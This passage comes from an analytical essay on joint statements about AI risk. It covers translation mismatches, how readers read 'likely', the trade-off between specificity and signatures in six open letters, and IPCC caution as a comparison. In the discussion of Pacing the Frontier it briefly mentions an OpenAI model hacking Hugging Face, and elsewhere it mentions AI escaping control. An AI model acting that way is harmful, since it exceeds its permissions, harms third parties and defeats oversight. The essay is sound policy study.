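| Damage, in the section on cyberattacks | "Some damage is now likely" | Some damage is now hard to avoid |
| Damage, in the conclusion | "Significant damage is likely in the coming year" | Major damage may occur within the coming year |
| Money at stake | Trillions of dollars | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Lives at stake | Millions | Tens of millions |

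The English and Chinese definitions of non-state actors, both in a footnote, differ on the realistic case of a private company that hacks foreign power stations under a contract with its own government. The English definition covers the company because it is a non-governmental entity, but the Chinese definition excludes it because it has a government's authorisation.

"Minimal capacity" can also mean either extremely limited resources or limited technical ability. A skilled hacker with no money fits only the first meaning, while a rich gang with no programmers fits only the second. The news summary above the Chinese statement describes the attackers as having limited technical ability, and Tsinghua University's English-language report uses the phrase "minimal technical capacity". The forecast is much more alarming if it concerns people with no skill than if it concerns people with no budget.

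The mismatched figures look like translation mistakes. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands and hundred millions, so translators cannot simply carry over the English units. The translation gets one character wrong in each figure, with 数千亿 instead of 数万亿 for "trillions" and 数千万 instead of 数百万 for "millions". The first error makes the sum of money ten times too small and the second makes the number of lives ten times too large, so a deliberate attempt to soften or sharpen the text seems unlikely.

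The translation also changed both uses of "likely", making one nearly certain and the other only possible. The Chinese word in the conclusion, 可能, can mean anything from "might" to "probably", so the translator may have considered it equivalent to "likely". Other signs of haste include a bullet point that runs the last two biological priorities together. The news summary also introduces the attackers' new powers with 有望, which Chinese writers normally reserve for welcome prospects.

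A Chinese official who relies on the translation will get different definitions and figures from those in the English, though these differences don't suggest that signatories bargained over separate texts. The page labels the English as the original, so a reader who notices a discrepancy knows which version to check.

The 2023 Oxford statement also differs between languages, and the Chinese version is stronger. In the English text that CHAI published, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but the Chinese uses 将 ("will") instead of "may". The English version says developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems won't cross red lines, while the Chinese says they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which is closer to a licence.

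### What readers make of "likely"

Even people who speak the same language can interpret a word like "likely" differently. The best evidence comes from experiments with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel officially defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" as at least 90 per cent, and "very unlikely" as no more than 10 per cent.

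David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers in the United States sentences from one of the panel's reports and asked them what probabilities the words conveyed. Answers varied widely, and the volunteers tended to read "very likely" as less likely, and "very unlikely" as more likely, than the panel intended. Giving people the panel's table of definitions did not solve the problem, but printing the numerical range next to the word in each sentence helped more.

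Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson (2014) repeated the exercise with 25 samples of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again placed the probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the authors meant, and including numbers in the sentence again brought readers' estimates nearer to the official meanings. The pattern was very similar across the samples, so it is not peculiar to English or to American readers.

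The volunteers were members of the public, and AI researchers might be more consistent with one another. But the London signatories had no official scale. A signatory who put the chance of significant damage at 55 per cent and one who put it at 95 per cent could both have accepted "likely". If policymakers read the word as the volunteers did, they will tend to underestimate how worried the second signatory was. A percentage in brackets would have helped policymakers, but the signatories would first have had to agree on one.

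## Breadth of endorsement against specific recommendations

Some of the London scientists might have refused to sign if they had printed a percentage next to "likely". Organisers of open letters face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They want breadth of endorsement, meaning many signatures from people with different employers, countries and views, but also want to ask for something definite.

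The supposed tradeoff is a testable claim that, for a given group of people and a given amount of drafting effort, each added detail usually loses more signatories than it wins. Every detail gives people one more thing to disagree with, but it can also attract people who dislike empty statements. An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy signed a letter in July 2026 and called it the first of its kind that seemed reasonable, because the signatories were asking the government for something that companies could not do alone.

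### A limit that drafters can move

Suppose 1,000 people would sign a general warning about AI, and each detail the organisers add puts off 10% of those who remain. After five details, about 590 are left. If the organisers test their wording first and find five details that each put off only 2%, they keep about 904. The second text is as specific as the first but has about 50% more signatures.

Better drafting has eased the trade-off between specificity and breadth of support, but even careful organisers lose signatories with each detail they add. Economists would say that a text is on the Pareto frontier if nobody could make it more specific without losing signatories. Most first drafts probably fall short of that frontier, so their writers can make them more specific for a while before losing anyone.

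*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter from employees of competing AI companies, is an example of such improvements. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, placed the letter on the Pareto frontier. He credited three choices: the letter asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, used "pace" where earlier letters had used "pause", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome could be.

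Only the first choice, asking for preparation rather than a slowdown, clearly broadens support without making the statement vaguer. People who think a slowdown is premature can still sign. Two OpenAI employees signed from very different positions: Leo Gao wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race, while Dean Ball wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Leaving out the worst outcome gains signatures by removing content. The word "pace" is harder to classify, because it could mean anything from a slightly slower year to a complete halt, and some of its appeal may come from that vagueness.

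Nate Soares, whose institute has warned of extinction for years, reviewed the letter clause by clause and would have written that society may need "the option to stop" before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred this version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. Soares also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models breaking out of secure systems, while some signatories meant machines that displace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but called the ambiguity deliberate and approved of it. Neither man drafted the letter, so both were guessing at how its wording was chosen.

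### Six sign-on texts compared

The table applies the five-part specificity check to six texts that people could sign but not amend. The figures in brackets are the points for who, what, how much, by when and on what trigger.

| Text | Length | Signatories | Who they are | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words | 31,810 | Researchers, technology founders, members of the public | 4½ (1, 1, 1, 1, ½) |
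| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | More than 350 at launch | Researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | ½ (0, 0, ½, 0, 0) |
| Call for AI red lines, September 2025 | About 180 words | More than 300, plus over 90 organisations | Nobel laureates, former heads of state and ministers, senior AI company staff | 3 (1, ½, ½, 1, 0) |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 words | Almost 65,000 | Researchers, artists, politicians of left and right, members of the public | 2½ (0, 1, 1, 0, ½) |
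| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | About 160 words | 1,386 | Employees of competing AI companies, some of them very senior | 1½ (1, ½, 0, 0, 0) |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | 69 words | More than 1,000 | Safety researchers, accelerationists, AI ethicists, academics, writers | ½ (½, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

The pause letter scores highest. It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It loses half a point because it gives no way to measure how powerful a system is.

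The tradeoff seems reversed in these figures, since the two texts with the most signatures are among the three with the highest scores, but the signature counts are not comparable. Anyone could sign the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, while the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* invites people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and only employees of AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*.

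Signature counts also depend on when they are taken. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names on the pause letter just after its release, and the total in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* is almost thirty times that. The statement on Anthropic had about 430 signatures on the evening of 19 November 2026, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. Five days later, with the wording unchanged, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) put the number above 1,000 in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

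### Why the 2023 sentence has no measures in it

The extinction statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and adds only that the risk belongs alongside others such as pandemics and nuclear war. That comparison scores half a point for "how much", but the statement doesn't assign anyone a task.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told *The New York Times* when the statement came out that the organisers had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message. The newspaper also reported that he wanted the statement to be short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies could unite behind it.

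Leaving out the remedies in order to unite people who disagree counts as dilution, but a single author might also have left them out to keep the message memorable. Hendrycks used the word differently, to describe a text that loses force because it contains too much.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was also meant to open up discussion of the most severe risks, because people found it hard to voice concern about them. The organisers wanted a succinct statement that would create common knowledge of how many experts shared the concern, meaning that people would know this and know that others knew it too. A list of remedies would have made this harder, because a missing name could then have meant disagreement with a single remedy rather than a lack of concern about the risks.

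### A deadline without the lines

The red lines call is an unusual compromise. It asks governments to reach an international agreement "by the end of 2026" but leaves the most important detail, what the agreement should prohibit, for them to decide.

Segerie's explanation that naming a line might have ended the project is consistent with the rest of the campaign's website. The organisers list examples, including bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on AI systems that pretend to be human, but say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any of them. They also warn that their answers to common questions may not reflect every signatory's views. They describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and present this as an advantage of the proposal.

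Suppose the United States, China and some other countries sign a treaty in December 2026 that keeps AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, with inspections to enforce it. Because the call lacks that detail, they would have a good claim to have met its request, although the treaty would do nothing about engineered pandemics, mass unemployment or several other dangers that the call mentions. Two of the organisers' own examples would be even easier to agree on. The organisers note that the United States and China have already agreed on the nuclear principle, and that all 193 members of UNESCO have adopted the principle against social scoring and mass surveillance.

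The signatories asked for red lines that are operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms", so governments could not meet the request merely by repeating their old promises. That clause apparently did not deter the former ministers, perhaps because it is easy to support enforcement before anyone has specified what the authorities will enforce.

The call had more than 200 prominent supporters at its launch, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), and later passed 300. By contrast, the London IDAIS statement is long and fairly specific but has few signatories.

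### Specific details and costly demands

The pause letter shows that a specific statement can still attract many signatories, which makes it the most awkward case for the tradeoff. It does not refute the tradeoff, because the claim compares more and less detailed versions of the same text, and a vaguer letter from the same organisers might have attracted even more signatories.

This is partly because people can sign a text without agreeing with every detail. Two days after the letter was published, the Future of Life Institute (2023) said that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent", and that this was fine. It also admitted that some people had maliciously added names that did not belong there. Some genuine signatories later told interviewers that they had never expected a pause.

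A historian could sign the letter without giving anything up, but the head of a lab stood to lose a great deal from a six-month pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, although all three signed the extinction statement two months later. The letter's details seem to have deterred few people overall, but those few were the people who could have carried out the request.

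The size of the demand, rather than its precision, may have put them off. The specificity check separates the two, but they are easy to confuse in practice because organisers often add details that also make a text more demanding. The superintelligence statement is less specific than the red lines call of a month earlier, yet it demands far more of AI companies. In it, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, but named nobody to impose the ban and gave no date.

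Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed both the red lines call and *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), nobody in OpenAI's leadership signed the superintelligence statement, and that presumably includes Pachocki. If so, he signed texts scoring 3 and 1½ for specificity but not one scoring 2½. The size of the demand can explain that pattern, but specificity can't. It is also possible that nobody asked him to sign the superintelligence statement.

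The same source found that six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed the superintelligence statement. *Pacing the Frontier* had 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google within a day or so of its release in July 2026, according to a count by the researcher Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz quotes. The increase is far too large for one point on a five-point scale to explain. The new letter did not ask companies to give up anything immediately, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so their staff had less reason to fear for their careers. Recent events had also changed minds, including an OpenAI model's hack of another company, Hugging Face, shortly before the letter.

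Not every company head refuses a costly text. Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed the superintelligence statement.

### A pointed accusation and a vague request

*The MisAnthropic Statement* came out on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse the company of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

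People with opposing views on AI signed the statement. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of accelerationism (the view that people should build AI as fast as possible), signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement's best-known branch under the name Beff Jezos. Three leaders of PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful models, also signed. Hendrycks said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

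One explanation for the statement's broad support is that it commits signatories to almost nothing. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, thought it so vague that just about anyone could feel comfortable signing. But the article also quotes Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, who agreed that Anthropic was seeking power and still found the statement "too strong for my taste".

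Both reactions make sense if the accusation is separated from the request. The accusation names a company and makes checkable claims, such as that it weakened its pledges. The request is that "we must reject its reckless attempt to amass power", which could mean refusing to buy the shares, resigning from the company, passing a law or merely disapproving. The five-part check applies to the request, so the statement scores as low as the extinction sentence and is a poor counterexample to the tradeoff. Its drafters combined a specific accusation with a very vague recommendation, and the opposed camps probably could not have agreed on a more specific one. Verdon would presumably have left if the text had asked Anthropic to stop training models, as would the PauseAI leaders if it had asked governments to leave AI developers alone.

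The wording of the accusation also helped, particularly "self-serving regulation", because people could sign it with different offences in mind. According to Dellinger, Verdon worries that Anthropic will lock its competitors into safety requirements. In the announcement that Constantin summarises, the Center for AI Safety makes nearly the opposite charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. If the company backed a law requiring every developer to run expensive safety tests, an accelerationist could call this self-serving regulation, while many safety researchers would welcome it. If it instead lobbied to soften the tests, the safety researchers might well object and the accelerationist approve.

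Authorship of the statement is slightly unclear. The Center for AI Safety wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" a coalition in signing, but Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in its newsletter six days later that it had led the statement. The Center has published no drafts, so the double meaning may be an accident.

The pointed wording did keep some people from signing. Hendrycks wrote that numerous AI safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. He did not identify them, and as an organiser he had an interest in suggesting that support extended beyond the signatories. But Lambert, who shared part of the concern, publicly refused to sign because of the wording. Soares, who had complained of soft-pedalling in July, did sign. He apparently wanted a blunter description of the danger,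 and the statement included one, along with a vaguer recommendation.

### What six chosen cases cannot prove

The six letters in the table cannot settle whether detail loses signatories. They all attracted attention, and a larger sample chosen in the same way would not be much better. If an organiser drafted a precise letter, found twenty people willing to sign and gave up, that letter would probably never appear in a table. The table also omits some well-supported texts, such as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which American trade unions, Christian groups and progressive Democrats all endorsed.

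The causation may also run in the other direction, because organisers choose wording to suit the people they hope will sign. A text may be vague because its drafters wanted prime ministers to sign it, and those prime ministers might have signed a more specific one if offered it.

The signatory counts of four letters from 2026 fit the tradeoff between breadth and specificity, but they don't establish it, because the letters also went to different communities. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared *Pacing the Frontier* with two letters on how independent evaluators should examine AI companies and one on human rights that his own organisation helped to produce. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatories, while the others, on narrower subjects, had more than 200, 141 and 84. One letter was reserved for employees of AI companies, for example, so an academic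 in Delhi could not have signed it.

Pielemeier found that the four texts had a lot in common. All of them treated independent oversight as essential, for example, yet relatively few people signed more than one. He saw this as a failure to coordinate. It also suggests that detail could reduce a letter's signatures in another way, by splitting people who broadly agree into smaller groups, each with its own text.

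The counts don't show how many people had the chance to sign and didn't. Trask tried to account for this in *Pacing the Frontier* by dividing his totals by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. He got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google. These percentages don't distinguish people who read the letter and refused from people who never saw it, and Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff.

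Organisers could easily test whether adding a deadline reduces support for a statement. They could invite 400 researchers, chosen at random from a larger list, and send half of them a version with a deadline and the other half the same version without it. If 60 per cent accepted the vaguer text and 50 per cent the more specific one, the difference would be barely statistically significant, so a larger group would be better. The organisers would have to tell people that two versions existed and ask them again before publishing either. Some would find that awkward, but organisers would know how many people refused instead of having to predict it.

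### What readers do with expert agreement

Giving up content for broader endorsement makes sense only if that endorsement changes what someone believes or does. Most experiments on this concern climate change and test how people respond when they learn how strongly scientists agree.

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), combined 43 experiments on contested scientific subjects. Telling people about the consensus raised their estimates of scientists' agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but changed their own beliefs about the facts by only 0.12. A typical person who saw the message gave a higher estimate of agreement than about 71 per cent of those who had not seen it. The same person's beliefs about the facts were closer to the consensus than those of only about 55 per cent, where 50 would mean no effect.

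In a later experiment, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) also measured support for action. They recruited 10,527 people online and told some of them how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message corrected misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations and shifted beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10. It shifted worry by 0.05, which was too little to distinguish from no effect, and did not directly increase support for public action. A stronger message, which added that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis, worked no better.

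*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment on Americans that varied how far scientists seemed to agree. Even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy. A couple of quotations can also change how much agreement people perceive. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on a panel agreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at distinguishing the claims that nearly all the economists accepted from those that divided them, even though they had the actual numbers in front of them.

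Together, the experiments suggest that a long list of signatories will do little by itself to increase public support for a policy. A statement that prominent experts attack on the day it appears may do worse than one they don't publicly oppose. That would be an argument for a modest kind of breadth, where avoiding a public quarrel matters more than collecting another thousand signatures.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment on a joint statement about AI risk, and the climate results may not carry over. Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues found larger effects among people who were less familiar with the message, so a public that has heard less about expert opinion on AI might respond more strongly. But the climate messages gave the percentage of experts in the field who agreed, which was very high, while an open letter gives only the number of people who signed. A letter could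 have more than 1,000 signatories whether nearly all experts agreed with it or most disagreed. For many claims about AI risk, an accurate percentage would be much lower than the one for climate change, and reporting it might persuade people of the opposite.

A useful experiment would show some people the same recommendation signed by 30 people, by 1,000 people, or by people from opposed camps, and show others a more specific version with fewer signatures. It could then measure whether participants support a particular law, since people who agree that AI is dangerous may not support it.

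### Readers inside governments and companies

Policymakers and company managers may be more important audiences than the general public. One commenter under Mowshowitz's article, who mentioned occasionally speaking to policymakers, found such letters extremely useful because credible public signals give officials cover for a wider range of actions. Another doubted that *Pacing the Frontier* would change American policy at all, and thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management. These remarks are anonymous, but the disagreement matters because a broad letter can give an official cover, while a manager under pressure can ignore it unless it asks for something definite.

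Letters can also change what people in the field expect of one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who publishes forecasts about AI, became more optimistic after seeing how many employees had signed. An engineer who has worried in private learns from such a list that peers at rival companies will voice the same concern publicly. Fortune (2026) called the list striking for an industry whose members normally compete fiercely. A letter doesn't need a detailed text to have these effects, which may be why a very short sentence could serve the same purpose in 2023.

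Broad endorsement does not give anyone a way to hold the signatories to what they signed. Dellinger dismissed the extinction sentence as agreeable and "ultimately meaningless", pointing out that Hendrycks was now campaigning against Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it. "Meaningless" is too harsh, since the heads of three rival companies publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction by signing. But the sentence's 22 words contain nothing that Anthropic could clearly have broken. The most concrete breach the coalition alleges instead concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling more dangerous models. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from that policy in February 2026. Critics could make that charge only because the earlier version was specific enough for them to see what had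 been removed.

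## Understatement in climate assessments as a comparison

Readers of joint statements on AI risk can rarely compare two published versions, as Anthropic's critics could with its policy. Climate science has a much fuller published record. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published assessments since 1990. Scientists write the long chapters and governments approve a short summary, so anyone can check what the summary leaves out. Enough time has also passed to compare some of the older forecasts with what happened.

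### How the IPCC agrees on a text

Two United Nations agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and it has 195 member countries. Its three working groups review published research on the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it.

Governments influence the text before anyone writes it, because they approve the outline. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, report that some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at that stage. The authors then write the chapters themselves, and governments and outside experts comment on drafts.

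Delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, usually over a week. The authors sit on the podium and judge whether each proposed change matches the chapters. When delegates can't agree, some of them negotiate in a side room or a corridor and bring back new wording. A sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak.

Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, adds that governments often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. Sessions can also end in a rush. The one that closed the first assessment finished at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates on the podium shouting at each other. The Associated Press, in an account quoted by Grist, thought the diplomats at a later session had won through persistence and deadlines, although scientists noted that they had the last say.

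IPCC authors can usually stop governments from making a change to the summary that contradicts their chapters, because overriding them would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. They have less power over deletions, since a summary can omit a finding without misstating it. John Broome, a philosopher and IPCC author, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report. The authors threatened to resign, which "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

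*Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021) is an ethnographic study (a close study of how people work together) of how participants negotiated the summary of that synthesis report. It found that they agreed on the document as a whole, through layers of compromise, rather than on each statement separately. Participants can accept a weak sentence in exchange for a strong one elsewhere, as in vote trading over research topics.

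### The missing ice in the sea-level forecast

The best-known dispute about IPCC understatement concerns a number that scientists chose, the 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. Most of this rise came from water expanding as it warms and from melting mountain glaciers, which scientists could calculate reasonably well. But ice sheets also lose ice when their glaciers flow faster into the sea, and the models handled this badly. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up in about five weeks and the glaciers behind it sped up, neither of which the models captured.

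RealClimate (2007), a website run by climate scientists, broke down the IPCC's projection of sea-level rise for the warmest scenario. The best estimates were 28 cm from expansion, 12 cm from glaciers and minus 3 cm from the ice sheets, for a total of 37 cm. The ice-sheet figure was negative because the IPCC expected Antarctica to gain more ice at its surface than Greenland lost. For faster ice flow, the IPCC assumed that the contribution observations suggested for 1993–2003, between 0 and 0.7 mm a year, would stay constant, which adds at most 7 cm over a century. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres, though its collapse would probably take centuries or longer.

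Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that policymakers needed to hear about "the more extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or downplay". Extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* show that their complaint was partly about false precision. The IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise was narrower than its 2001 range and had a lower upper end, even though new observations had made the ice models look less reliable. The 2001 summary gave a figure for West Antarctica's possible contribution after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica.

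Scientists stopped agreeing about the ice sheet between the two reports. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer later investigated why, and Curry (2012) reposted their study's abstract in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*. Because the experts no longer agreed on a number, the summary left it out, and readers could easily mistake the omission for a lack of danger.

Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports and knew the process well, but *The Limits of Consensus* is a short commentary in which he and his co-authors only presumed that a lack of consensus explained the omission. In a reply summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), the writers accused them of "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the working group to understate the risk.

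*Climate change prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, identifies four options that the IPCC authors had. They could use the existing ice models and warn readers about them, publish several rough estimates side by side, present their range as a probable lower bound, or assume that ice flow would stay roughly constant. They chose the last. Several of them said in interviews that this was the best judgement possible with the information they had. Better methods for rough estimates were being developed, but the papers describing them missed the IPCC's deadline.

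A careful author working alone might also have declined to estimate something so uncertain, so the missing estimate is weak evidence of dilution. It is harder to explain why the IPCC didn't call its range of 18–59 cm a lower bound, since that would have required no new research. The IPCC did warn in the summary that ice might contribute more, but the range is easier to remember than the caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres by 2100, though it is too early to know which figure is closest.

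### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues thought the sea-level forecast was part of a pattern. They proposed that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, and so tend to err "on the side of least drama".

Comparisons of IPCC forecasts with measurements have found understatement in some areas. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models predicted. Temperature forecasts fit this pattern less well. The first IPCC report predicted more warming than occurred, and the next three, taken together, were about right.

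Brysse and O'Reilly also interviewed ozone and ice-sheet scientists between 2008 and 2011. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, said that "the more extreme possibilities have been underemphasised" in each one. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, believed that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the published ones. If he was right, these forecasts were diluted even when measured against the median signatory's view. But this was his impression of other scientists' views, and nobody had polled them.

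Part of this caution may come from experience. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable attack on scientists for understating a threat.

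They used the debate over the dinosaurs' extinction to show that outside pressure was not the whole explanation. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had caused the extinction, partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no industry or government had a stake in the answer. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist, suspected something similar in his own field. After John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate, colleagues who called the warning alarmist seemed to gain authority, and cautious scientists seemed to have more success getting research money.

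This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only a few forecasts, and the comparisons used overlapping data. A model that leaves out fast-moving ice will predict too little sea-level rise even if its users are not cautious. Oppenheimer co-wrote both *The Limits of Consensus* and *Climate change prediction*, so they are not independent assessments. Brysse and colleagues suspected that the bias is stronger in groups than in individuals, which is the point most relevant to joint statements, but they offered this as a question for further research.

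### Counting cautious words

*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) measured caution by counting the terms IPCC authors use for confidence and probability. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, and use a separate scale for probabilities. The researchers counted 3,191 of these terms in the 2013 report on physical science. In its Summary for Policymakers, 59 per cent of the 136 confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58 per cent of the 120 probability terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The researchers called this tone remarkably conservative.

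The count does not show that the IPCC understated anything, because medium confidence may have been the right level. It also excludes the firmest findings, since IPCC authors can state facts without a rating. For example, they stated as fact that the combined influences on the climate had a warming effect. They then rated ten separate influences, such as carbon dioxide and changes in land use, and gave six of them low or medium confidence. A more detailed report will contain more hedges even if its authors are certain of the main point.

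If governments had pushed for softer language, the summary they approved should be more hedged than the chapters they didn't edit. Average confidence was 3.3 out of 5 in the summary and between 3.1 and 3.5 elsewhere in the report. On this measure, the scientists had already hedged their language before the delegates arrived. But a word count can't detect findings that governments removed altogether.

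### What governments removed in Berlin

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on ways to limit climate change. The draft included graphs that grouped countries by income and showed each group's emissions. The 1992 UN climate treaty had instead divided countries into developed and developing ones, and gave the developed countries heavier duties. The graphs drew attention to the rapid growth of emissions in middle-income countries such as China while negotiators were working towards the Paris Agreement.

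Several governments did not want the summary to affect those talks, according to De Pryck and Hulme. The delegates removed the graphs, although the data stayed in the underlying report. A paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked caused a similar conflict. Frustrated authors later complained that they had produced a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

This is dilution in the strict sense, because no new evidence had appeared and the scientists kept the same figures in their own chapters. But the choice to group countries by income also affected which countries appeared responsible. Grouping them by emissions per person, or by total emissions since 1850, would have given a different answer. Hughes found that 34 per cent of the people who drafted summaries for the last two completed rounds of assessment came from the United States, Germany and Britain, and that developing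 countries used approval sessions to challenge how those drafters described the problem.

The two kinds of caution seem to affect different sentences. Scientists were careful about how bad climate change might get, while governments fought over who was responsible and which policies had worked. The division isn't perfect, though. De Pryck and Hulme note that government comments on drafts can prompt authors to censor themselves, which an outsider would see as the scientists' own caution. Governments have also repeatedly tried to weaken the science directly, as Saudi Arabia and the United States did in the IPCC's early years by trying to focus the debate on uncertainty.

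### Errors in the other direction

The IPCC has also exaggerated. Its 2007 report on the effects of climate change said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, about three centuries too early. The mistake was in a chapter, not the summary, so delegates had never examined it line by line. It was a careless error and shows little about how groups negotiate, but it does show that many cautious reviewers can still miss an alarming sentence.

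The IPCC's view of hurricanes is a better counterexample, because it was a deliberate judgement. In 2007 the IPCC concluded that the trend towards more intense tropical storms was likely to continue. In 2010, ten specialists with a wide range of opinions gave a slightly weaker forecast.

Later reports also included extreme outcomes. The 2013 summary stated that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push sea levels substantially above the likely range this century. The 2021 summary added a figure. It stated that, with very high emissions, scientists could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100, though they had low confidence in this estimate. Governments approved that summary line by line too. Consensus writing can therefore include a frightening possibility if its authors agree on how to label it as unlikely or poorly understood, but it took 14 years to get from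 59 cm to a summary that mentioned two metres.

### Does this carry over to AI?

Some AI researchers want to copy the IPCC but worry that they would also copy its caution. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposed that NeurIPS, an AI research conference, set up a standing working group and survey researchers before and after public debates. He accepted that a focus on consensus can hide extreme possibilities, and pointed out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel that publishes only what everyone accepts will therefore leave out those risks first.

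*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Participants liked the idea of a body that would compare independent risk models, as the IPCC does. But they thought the IPCC's need for consensus had let governments press for conservative estimates, and they expected AI developers to apply similar pressure. They hoped to insulate such a body from outside interests. This would probably solve only part of the problem, because in the climate case scientists made the sea-level decision themselves. An independent panel of AI researchers could still leave out whatever it didn't know how to calculate.

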